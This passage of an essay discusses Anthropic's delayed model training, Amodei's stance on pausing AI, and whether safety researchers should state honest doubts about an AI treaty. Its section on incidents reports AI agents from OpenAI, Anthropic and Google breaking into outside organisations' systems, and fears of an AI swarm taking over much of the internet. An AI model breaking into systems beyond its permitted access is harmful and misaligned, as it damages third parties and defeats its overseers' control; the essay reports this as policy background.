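In the same essay that announced the delay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

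Only the first reason depends on what others would do. If China and every company agreed to a verified pause, it would still delay AI's benefits, and Amodei would presumably still think that AI could be built safely. No conditional offer can answer those objections. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would not want an indefinite pause even if it included all relevant parties, and would like him to say plainly whether he would.

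If Amodei would accept a universal pause, campaigners should work on inspections and on persuading Beijing. If he would refuse one, better inspections will not change his mind, and campaigners should argue with him about how safe the technology is. Both readings are possible because he does not separate whether a pause is feasible from whether it is desirable. An official who wants to avoid a treaty can quote him saying "infeasible", even though he has just asked for a limit on how fast AI is developed.

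### What outsiders can and cannot check

The harshest critics think the November announcement was largely for show. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company also decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing new models, with Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more on 9 November. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

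The blogger does believe the delay is real. He reports that Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as a delay of "more than a month" that might make it lose ground to competitors. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because the company was warning investors about a risk, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could provide even better evidence, and Anthropic would lose little by letting one publish the dates.

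It is harder to tell whether the delay hurt the company. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest listing on record. On the day of the essay they rose 15.9%, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a large share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

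The pledges might also suit the companies. A company with $81 billion can afford testing, evaluators and a 90-day wait more easily than one trying to catch up. Critics made the same accusation about licences in 2023. It is stronger now because Amodei's proposed law includes binding rules that his company could help to write. He wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which protects small start-ups but not a well-funded challenger about to reach it.

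Critics also objected to a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. By 30 November, Amodei was writing that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further. Perhaps the criticism changed his position, or perhaps the essay was for the public and the draft for legislators. The text of the next bill the company supports should help show which explanation is right.

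The steps can still be worthwhile, because a company can profit from a rule that also makes everyone safer, and nobody seriously expected Anthropic to volunteer for a rule that would ruin it. The stronger objection is that the delay was supposed to show rivals that restraint is possible, but a rival that cannot see the delay has no more reason to hold back than it had in October.

### Words or incidents

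Amodei says he changed his mind because of two developments. AI had begun to speed up AI research, "since roughly this summer", and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He does not say that campaigners or the researchers who signed the 2023 letters persuaded him, and he still thinks the pause they asked for was a mistake. People like to believe that evidence persuaded them rather than other people's pleading, so his account is not conclusive, but it fits the dates.

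The July break-in does not explain all of these proposals. Anthropic made its first conditional pledge in June, and Amodei asked that month for the government to have the power to block models, before anyone had disclosed the break-in. The incident may explain why he went from asking for tests to asking for a slower pace, but it can't explain his June request.

The incidents also affected companies differently. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a similar case in August. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google kept releasing models that autumn, which suggests that such incidents aren't enough to make a company slow down. OpenAI's incident was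 the most alarming, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest may come from what company leaders already believed. Anthropic's leaders had been talking about losing control of AI for years.

Trump still refused binding limits after the incidents and the essays. Washington did make a smaller change in the accord of 29 September, which endorsed outside checks. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators 17 days earlier, and new incidents kept coming out that month. The timing suggests that the incidents made the White House want to sign something and that the companies had a suitable text in mind, much as Kingdon would have predicted. Nobody has published the drafting history that would confirm this. Congress may provide another test, since the balance of power there is about to shift and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions.

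Anthropic faces its own test sooner, in January, when it has to start training its next model or announce a longer delay. Unless its evaluators are free to say which it has done, its rivals will have to rely on the company's own account.

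## Arguments for and against voicing honest pessimism

Suppose a safety researcher wants an AI treaty but thinks it has only a 10% chance of success, and a senator who supports it asks to meet her. She could lie and say she expects it to succeed, stay silent about its chances, decline to forecast because she knows little about diplomacy, or volunteer her doubt. People who argue about whether doubters should speak up often treat lying, silence and declining to forecast as the same thing, but a good reason not to volunteer a doubt may not justify lying about it.

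### Reasons to keep a doubt private

The main argument for silence has three premises:

1. An agreement might prevent a catastrophe.
2. Saying publicly that it will probably fail makes it less likely.
3. Nobody who hears the doubt will make a better decision because of it.

If all three are true, voicing the doubt does harm and no good, so the researcher should keep it to herself.

The argument against voicing pessimism about a treaty has three premises. The first is that the treaty might prevent a catastrophe, which anyone who wants one accepts. The second is that voicing doubt makes the treaty less likely. Whether it does depends on the speaker and the moment, because most remarks never reach a negotiator who is close to changing his mind. The third, that nobody can use the information, is the weakest. Television viewers can't do much with a researcher's guess about Beijing, but a senator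 has to decide how much time to spend on a treaty and how much on a domestic law that could pass this year.

Even where this argument works, it supports only silence, and a rule of staying silent would lose much of its benefit if it became publicly known. If senators knew that safety researchers never mentioned their doubts about treaties, they would have no reason to take silence as a hopeful sign.

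The other argument for restraint is that safety researchers who make political forecasts give a false impression of how much they know. Their expertise is in AI models, not diplomacy, but listeners may trust these forecasts as much as their technical judgements.

AI researchers' lack of political expertise is a good reason for modesty, but it applies equally to a researcher who tells a rally that a treaty is within reach. Specialists in politics haven't earned much confidence either. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that 284 experts had forecast political and economic events less accurately than simple statistical rules. The argument for modesty also doesn't apply to technical doubts. A treaty's feasibility depends partly on whether inspectors could detect a secret training run, and negotiators need to hear about that from people who train models.

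### Leahy and Alfour against tactical silence

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) made a blunt case for candour. Leahy and Alfour, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, had talked about pauses with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They wrote that too many of these people thought it would be great if progress towards artificial general intelligence stopped, but considered this infeasible and so promoted something feasible instead. In Leahy and Alfour's account, these people expected to be taken less seriously if they asked for more, so they were tactical about what they said while avoiding outright lies.

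Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention. They thought many safety researchers privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped AI progress, and that continuing it meant a greater than 10% chance of everyone dying. But these researchers talked more loudly about milder policies. Outsiders concluded that the field considered further progress acceptable, and told Leahy and Alfour that they were in a minority.

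Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, the kind of company rule that Anthropic loosened in 2026. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended such policies but warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Leahy and Alfour complained that Dario Amodei had used these policies to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

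They admitted that honesty can look like a bad choice to the person deciding whether to speak, because it makes enemies and reduces influence. They still thought people should be honest, even when it seemed to them that honesty would increase the chance of doom. They argued that concealment has more unintended consequences than people expect, and that junior staff copy their leaders. They imagined a prominent research group and a major funder announcing that progress should stop. Safety staff at the AI companies would then say the same, followed by some of the companies' leaders, until they could all coordinate openly against anyone who kept racing.

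This is a political forecast, and Leahy and Alfour offered little evidence that the first announcement would lead to the rest. Their moral demand that people state their true beliefs about grave matters doesn't depend on the forecast, and it protects sincere doubters. They were attacking people who want a halt but speak only of what seems feasible. A researcher who says that she wants a halt but doesn't expect one is stating her true beliefs. They can tell her that she is wrong, but they can't consistently ask her to hide her doubt on the grounds that voicing it might do harm.

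They singled out Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had helped develop responsible scaling policies, for "the loudest silence". In the top-rated reply, Christiano wrote that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this seemed costly and politically challenging, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

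Christiano also linked to *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post he had written the week before, after several people asked for his views. He wrote that good responsible scaling policies could dramatically reduce the risk but were no substitute for regulation. He thought a lasting, well-enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce it further, but he didn't want that to be the only option because it would be difficult and have major drawbacks. The accusation that he had stayed silent was therefore wrong. Leahy and Alfour had a better case about emphasis, since a politician was more likely to hear of the policies than of a post in which their designer said a pause would be safer.

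Campaigners used Christiano's words against his own proposal despite his openness. His colleague Eric Neyman reported that the group Control AI had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square, playing a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. On the back of the truck was an attack on responsible scaling as "No checks, No limits, No control". Control AI's director also worked at Conjecture. Another commenter thought the quotations were accurate, but worried that passers-by would assume the people quoted agreed with the rest of the campaign.

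Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, doubted that Leahy and Alfour had described their targets' beliefs correctly. He wrote that many of these people thought policies other than a pause could bring the risk below 10%. He also thought it was hard to say which kind of pause would be better than good safety standards. For example, stopping the training of larger models might achieve little unless chip production mostly stopped too.

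On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Alfour also posted their essay, a reader objected that people can honestly campaign for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may ask for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Asking for $15 is dishonest only if they misrepresent their real preference elsewhere. This seems right, so working on a modest AI law is not itself evidence of deceit.

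Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would press a magic button that stopped all progress towards artificial general intelligence for 50 years. But he did not want to pressure scientists to call for a pause, because he thought a generic pause would be bad policy. He drew a comparison with climate change. In his view, scientists helped by saying that the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt the cause. The magic button ignores feasibility, so his answer shows what he wants to happen but not what he would advise a government to do.

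### What people lose when doubters stay quiet

People make plans based on what experts tell them. If doubters keep quiet, officials and donors may rely entirely on a treaty and not prepare for its failure. This is a reason for doubters to speak up, especially if a failed attempt would be worse than none. One person who replied to Leahy and Alfour feared it would be, because a failed attempt could push research into secrecy or into countries with looser rules.

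But people can also base their plans on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Another commenter recalled that just before the March 2023 pause letter, one of the most senior people in AI governance was saying that it was stupid and would make future policy work much harder. The story is anonymous and second-hand, but if it is accurate, anyone who followed that advice would have stayed away from a letter whose smaller requests governments began to act on within months. Doubts are more useful when they come with reasons, because listeners can then check whether those reasons still apply.

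Voicing doubts also helps people improve a treaty, especially when the doubts come from its supporters. Drafters can repair a flaw only if they know about it, and people who want the treaty to work have more reason than its opponents to suggest a repair.

Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance of being signed and, if signed, a 50% chance of working. An expert points out a gap in the inspections. Her criticism scares off some supporters, so the chance of signing falls to 9%. But the drafters close the gap, and the treaty now has a 70% chance of working if signed.

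| What the expert does | Chance of signature | Chance it works if signed | Chance of a working treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Says only that it will fail | 9% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Points out a gap, which the drafters close | 9% | 70% | 6.3% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that voicing a doubt can make a treaty less likely and still do more good than harm. They also give her a reason to tell the drafters privately first, since they might then fix the problem without the treaty losing supporters. If the drafters ignore her, she has a stronger reason to go public.

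If members of a movement hide their doubts, each hears only confidence from the others, and they may all overestimate how much support they have and choose unrealistic tactics. In a 2025 post, Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, described making a related mistake. He was more than 60% sure that making AI safe was hard enough to need a pause of at least six years. He had told people that even someone who thought this only 15% likely should obviously join his coalition for a global halt.

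Other researchers gave him counterarguments he hadn't considered. He realised he had imagined changing one belief while keeping all his others, although someone whose estimate was 15% would probably disagree with him about much else. He also admitted to a worse error, which was wanting his coalition to be more powerful than it was and trying a little to make others believe it was.

Arnold confessed to overstating agreement, not to hiding doubts about feasibility, and he still thinks a long pause is necessary. He also conceded that coalitions often win because their members believe in them more than the evidence justifies. Overconfidence can attract recruits, at least for a while, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a coalition is strong enough to demand a treaty. His example shows how easily a sincere advocate can overestimate how many people agree with him, and someone who voiced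 doubts openly might have corrected him sooner.

### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a similar conflict in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. Scientists had to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but they also wanted to prevent dangerous warming. That required public support, and winning it meant making dramatic statements and saying little about doubts. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both," but his critics often left that sentence out.

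Schneider was discussing doubts about the danger, while an AI researcher may instead be unsure whether a treaty is feasible. But if people learn that she hid those doubts, they may wonder what she is hiding about AI itself. If her warnings about the danger matter more than her support for one treaty, she shouldn't risk their credibility to protect the treaty.

Research on vaccines gives this argument some support. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, published in 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues compared vague reassurance about a Covid-19 vaccine with open statements about its features. Being open about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it reduced trust. If people respond similarly to AI researchers, admitting a doubt may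 reduce support for a treaty now but make later warnings more credible.

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues against the view that scientists have a basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent, using climate science as his example. As Figdor (2023) summarises his reasoning in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, the public learns from science by trusting that scientific institutions apply good standards, so the private beliefs of individual scientists matter less. On this view, a spokesperson may properly report a panel's conclusion even if she disagrees with it.

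John argues against transparency because people often have an idealised picture of science, so seeing how it really works can make them distrust sound results. He also argues that admitting uncertainty can paralyse policymakers. He accepts honesty as the default, but thinks institutions may sometimes give a falsely precise figure if that gets people to believe something true that they need to know. This is "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He proposes instead that scientists should avoid "wishful speaking", which means making poorly supported claims for reasons other than the evidence.

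John's argument offers less support than it first seems to for researchers who keep their doubts about a treaty to themselves. Well-leading is supposed to leave people with true beliefs, but a researcher who gives a treaty a 10% chance and lets a senator think it is likely has left him with a belief she considers false. The rule against wishful speaking applies to both sides. A campaigner breaks it by inventing good odds to encourage volunteers, and so does an AI company's employee who calls a pause impossible on little evidence because he wants to keep building.

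Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, points out that well-leading works only if the audience already trusts the speaker and she doesn't tell them what she is doing. It can backfire badly if people find out. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues debate the effects of trade agreements in seminars but leave the caveats out of public debate, because one should "never provide ammunition to the barbarians".

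John's evidence about openness includes climate scientists' emails that became public in 2009. Some looked damning to outsiders, although investigators found no fraud. But the scientists hadn't chosen to publish the emails, and some of the worst passages were about how to avoid sharing data, so the episode is at least as good an argument against secrecy as against transparency.

Figdor adds that scientific institutions compete with companies, campaign groups and partisan media for the public's trust. She thinks sincerity and honesty matter most for institutions that can't assume people will trust them over their competitors. AI safety researchers are in this position, since many politicians had not heard of their field a few years ago. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position.

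In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues for candour on practical grounds. Listeners who notice that a speaker is holding back his main concern conclude that he is confused or hiding something, and they don't see him as a reliable ally. Soares was criticising people who play down the danger, but a researcher who praises a treaty she expects to fail could lose listeners' trust in the same way.

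In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke suggests that experts can instead act as honest brokers, who set out the range of options and what each would involve. He distinguishes this role from that of issue advocates, who try to narrow a government's choices to the one they favour. He also warns about stealth advocates, who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science.

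An honest broker asked about AI would include a treaty among the options even if he thought it unlikely, and would explain the obstacles. Leaving it out because it seems infeasible would make a choice that belongs to the politician. But someone who badly wants a treaty may not be convincing in this role, and Pielke thought that groups with varied views often do it better than individuals. An open advocate can still be honest if she says what she wants and how likely she thinks it is.

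### Who is speaking, and to whom

None of these arguments justifies lying to the senator. The closest case is a negotiation in which a confident public forecast would make itself true, but then the speaker wouldn't need to lie.

Silence is harder to judge, because Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying is too broad. Daniel Filan, another commenter on their essay, said he takes iron supplements once a week. If he doesn't mention this, people will wrongly assume he doesn't take them, yet nobody would call him a liar. Silence deceives people when they have good reason to expect that they would have been told. An adviser who briefs a minister on a treaty and leaves out her main doubt is therefore deceiving the minister, but an unknown researcher can never mention treaties without deceiving anyone.

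Silence is much harder to excuse when someone asks a direct question. Eli Tyre, who had talked to people working on AI policy, thought they often left out their more extreme beliefs to keep their credibility. He considered this lying only if someone asked them outright and they implied that the risk was lower than they believed.

Declining to forecast is honest if the speaker has no useful estimate. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how soon it might matter. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, answered, "I don't know", and called it a really difficult question. He then recommended measures such as outside tests and audits.

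People who replied to Leahy and Alfour disagreed about this answer. One suspected it misrepresented what Matheny believed, while another thought he was expressing uncertainty about timing. A third, who checked the recording, said Matheny had avoided the question and considered this hiding rather than lying. None of them could know what he privately thought. "I don't know" is a good answer from someone who doesn't know, but it misleads if the speaker is withholding a firm estimate.

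Whether to volunteer a doubt depends most on how much influence the speaker has and what the audience can do with it.

| Speaker | Audience | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known researcher | Colleagues on a forum | Volunteer the doubt | They can correct it, and it is unlikely to affect negotiations |
| Famous AI scientist | Television viewers during treaty talks | Talk about the danger and, without special knowledge of diplomacy, decline to forecast | A guess could discourage negotiators and would not help viewers |
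| Government adviser | Minister deciding whether to negotiate | Volunteer the doubt and the reasons for it | The minister will rely on the advice |
| Inspection specialist | Treaty drafters | Report the flaw immediately | They can repair it |
| Campaign organiser | Volunteers and donors | Volunteer the doubt | They are giving up time and money |

The famous scientist has the strongest case for restraint, but it justifies only leaving out a weak forecast, not hiding a known flaw. Moore notes that people rarely judge experts on their own, and rely on representatives, journalists and campaign groups to examine the experts for them. A scientist who holds back in public can still explain a complicated doubt to these people in full.

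Speakers with something to gain should be more careful. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy set out his views on a pause after several people asked him to be explicit. He began by disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This disclosure lets readers decide how far to trust him on a question that affects his family's wealth.

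When the head of an AI company says that a pause won't happen because nobody will stop, he is partly forecasting his own behaviour. He should therefore also say whether his company would stop if the others did.

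## How to state a doubt about a treaty accurately

Campaigners for a treaty also express doubts about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposes a halt led by the United States and China. The draft agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed. Scher and colleagues say in the abstract that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

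"Infeasible" can mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence. An adviser who told a senator that even MIRI thinks a treaty is infeasible would be summarizing its view poorly, because Scher and colleagues also believe their plan would work technically if governments adopted it now.

| What the speaker may mean | Evidence that would support it | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty would do more harm than good | How much a delay reduces the danger, and what it costs | Technical researchers for the danger, but the rest depends on politics and values |
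| Nobody could verify it | Trials in which inspectors miss hidden chips or banned research | Technical researchers and intelligence agencies |
| Leaders do not want it now | Their statements, votes and negotiating positions | Diplomats and people who follow politics closely |
| Leaders would not want it even after clear evidence of danger | How they reacted to earlier incidents and briefings | Nobody reliably, though people who know the leaders have an advantage |
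| It would collapse later | The history of similar treaties, and how fast a cheat could catch up | Historians for the first, technical researchers for the second |

### What each claim depends on

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They favour it because they think racing is worse.

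Carlsmith gives a rough way to weigh a delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who counts only people alive today, the reduction has to be about 1 percentage point. A safety researcher may have an informed view of how much a year of research would reduce the risk, but she has no special authority on how much future generations matter.

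A researcher is in a much better position to judge verification. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. To detect banned research, they would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would suggest that someone had broken the rules. If the researcher expects this to fail, she can say whether she is worried that people would hide chips or that interviews would fail to uncover banned research.

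"Leaders do not want it now" is the easiest of the five claims to support, and it goes out of date fastest. Scher and colleagues date theirs, writing that "as of mid-2025" neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. A reader in late 2026 can see that this predates the two countries' announcement of a dialogue on superintelligence, and can check whether it still holds. Neither country has accepted a limit on training. Charbel Raphael, a safety researcher, similarly wrote that a "CERN for AI", a joint international laboratory, wasn't really within the Overton window. His remark is about current politics and doesn't imply that governments could never set one up.

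People often go from there to claiming that leaders would refuse even if the danger were clear. Scher and colleagues predict that leaders who understood the danger would act, because even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. But leaders may not act on a risk even when it justifies action. President Trump's refusal of binding limits after the break-ins of 2026 counts somewhat against their prediction, though a hacking incident is far from proof that AI could kill everyone. Carlsmith thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform people's lives. He cites an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. The comparison is optimistic, because nobody disputed that the Allies' enemy existed.

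Drafting a treaty now is probably wasted work if leaders wouldn't change their minds after a disaster, so that question matters most to anyone deciding whether to draft one.

A treaty could also collapse for technical reasons, because better algorithms would let a cheater do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain, at which 16 chips could do after five years what about 3,900 could do at the start. They therefore want to ban research into better algorithms as well, but concede that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

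Political collapse, for example if a new president withdraws, is a different problem. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, warns that if such a deal broke down, the rivals would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. He wants the deal to ensure that any data centres built under it would be destroyed if it failed. In the comments, someone proposed placing Chinese scientists in American laboratories and American scientists in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough that made superintelligence cheap, and either could use it in secret. The deal would survive only if each government was frightened enough to hold back even while suspecting that the other might not.

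### Giving odds without giving up

The AI Futures Project calls its plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the plan's authors put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

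They are much more confident about verification. They say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new centre. Engineers can check both figures. An official who hears all of this learns that the authors want a deal, do not expect one, and think the obstacle is political.

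Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sets out plans for different levels of political will instead of judging whether a treaty is feasible, so a reader who thinks a treaty is hopeless can still use the plans that don't need one. With strong international cooperation, he envisages ten years of careful work. If only the American government is committed, it might secure one to three years for safety, while a leading company acting alone might have a lead of two to nine months. With hardly any support, a small team inside a company would do what it could with limited computing power.

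### Rewriting a dismissal

Suppose a researcher tells an official, "A treaty to halt AI is infeasible. China would never keep to it." When he presses her, she might give this longer answer:

> I would like the United States and China to stop training more powerful models, provided each could check that the other had stopped. I think there is about a 7% chance that they will sign a treaty like that by the end of 2028. I would say 25% if an AI causes a disaster before then and both governments blame it on loss of control, and 2% otherwise. If they do sign, I give the treaty an even chance of lasting five years, mainly because I don't know how anyone would detect secret research on algorithms. I would be more hopeful if both countries let inspectors into a data centre for a trial, and less hopeful if a test team managed to hide a training run from the inspectors.

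The figures are invented, but they are consistent if she puts the chance of such a disaster at about 20%, since 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 2% = 6.6%.

| What she says | What it tells the official | What he might do |
|---|---|---|
| "Infeasible" | She is pessimistic, and may be an opponent | Drop the subject |
| She would like a verified halt | She is not an opponent | Ask for her help with a draft |
| 7% by the end of 2028 | He should not rely on a treaty | Work on a domestic law too |
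| 25% after a disaster, 2% without one | The odds could change suddenly | Have a text ready |
| An even chance of lasting five years | Algorithms are the weak point | Pay for research on detecting secret work |
| What would change her mind | Her doubt depends on things he can test | Propose a trial and ask her again afterwards |

The longer answer still conveys her doubt. It implies about a 3% chance that the two countries will sign a treaty by the end of 2028 and that it will last five years, which is bleaker than many people would guess from the word "infeasible". Someone more pessimistic could say 3% even after a disaster, and the official would then have a good reason to work on something else. If she thought a halt was a bad idea, her first sentence would have to say so.

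She should also tell him which parts she knows about. Her worry about algorithms comes from her own work, while her odds on a signature are an outsider's guess about what two governments will do. She could show how uncertain that guess is by giving a range such as 2–15% instead of 7%.

Even a good estimate of a treaty's odds is not enough to decide whether to pursue it. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that showing something is unlikely to work is different from showing that something else would help more. Suppose a year of diplomacy would raise the chance of a treaty from 7% to 9%, and the same effort would raise the chance of a domestic law from 60% to 61%. Diplomacy is the better use of the year unless the law would do more than twice as much good as the treaty.

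### What numbers do to trust

Researchers may worry that giving a wide range will make them look uninformed. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Participants read short texts about subjects such as British unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a range, and others read that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

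| Change compared with a single figure (in standard deviations) | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| With a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03, not significant |
| With a verbal statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Ranges therefore reduced trust much less than vague admissions of uncertainty did. Adding only a word such as "estimated" did not lower trust, but it also did not make people see the figure as less certain. The researchers then tested different versions of an article on the live BBC News website that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%. Among 1,531 readers who answered questions about it, those who also saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure less certain but no less trustworthy.

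Those figures described the present, but a treaty forecast is about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, included a short-term forecast in a study of 2,309 British adults in May 2020. Some read that Covid-19 would probably kill about 591 people a day in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Others read about the previous week's deaths. Adding a range had no significant effect in either group on trust in the number or in the people who produced it. Saying only that there was "some uncertainty" lowered trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale. In their larger study, of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the number, but only by 0.15 points.

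Kerr and colleagues, however, cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw one number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence, so a senator might react either way.

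None of these experiments tested a forecast about a treaty. The death figures came from data and statistical models, while a 5–20% chance of a deal between the United States and China is a judgement. The participants were members of the public, not officials, and none of them read a flat statement that something was infeasible. Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, so a researcher shouldn't expect to gain trust by giving a range. She should give one because it is more accurate, and she will probably lose little trust by doing so.

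### After someone else repeats it

A range doesn't help readers who never see it. Journalists find scientific uncertainty difficult to convey and regularly leave it out, according to earlier research cited by van der Bles and colleagues. If a plan's authors gave it a 5–20% chance of success, "AI treaty plan's authors expect it to fail" would be a fair headline, but it would leave out why they still recommend the plan. An opponent would have every reason to quote only the headline. Giving an exact figure doesn't prevent this kind of use either. Campaigners put Paul Christiano's estimate of the risk on a truck to attack his own policy.

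A doubt is harder to quote without its qualification when both are in the same sentence. If a report says "A treaty will probably fail. Better inspections would help", an opponent can quote the first sentence and leave out the second. If it says "Until inspectors can detect secret research, a treaty will probably fail", he has to cut the sentence in the middle, which careful readers may notice. A headline writer could still drop the first half, and nobody has tested whether this wording works for treaties.

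In a private meeting, the researcher can leave a written copy of her full answer so that the official's staff don't have to rely on his memory. A reporter may quote only one sentence, so she should choose one she would be content to see alone. "I want this treaty, but I don't expect it before 2029" states both her preference and her doubt. It leaves out the inspections, which the reporter may not ask about.
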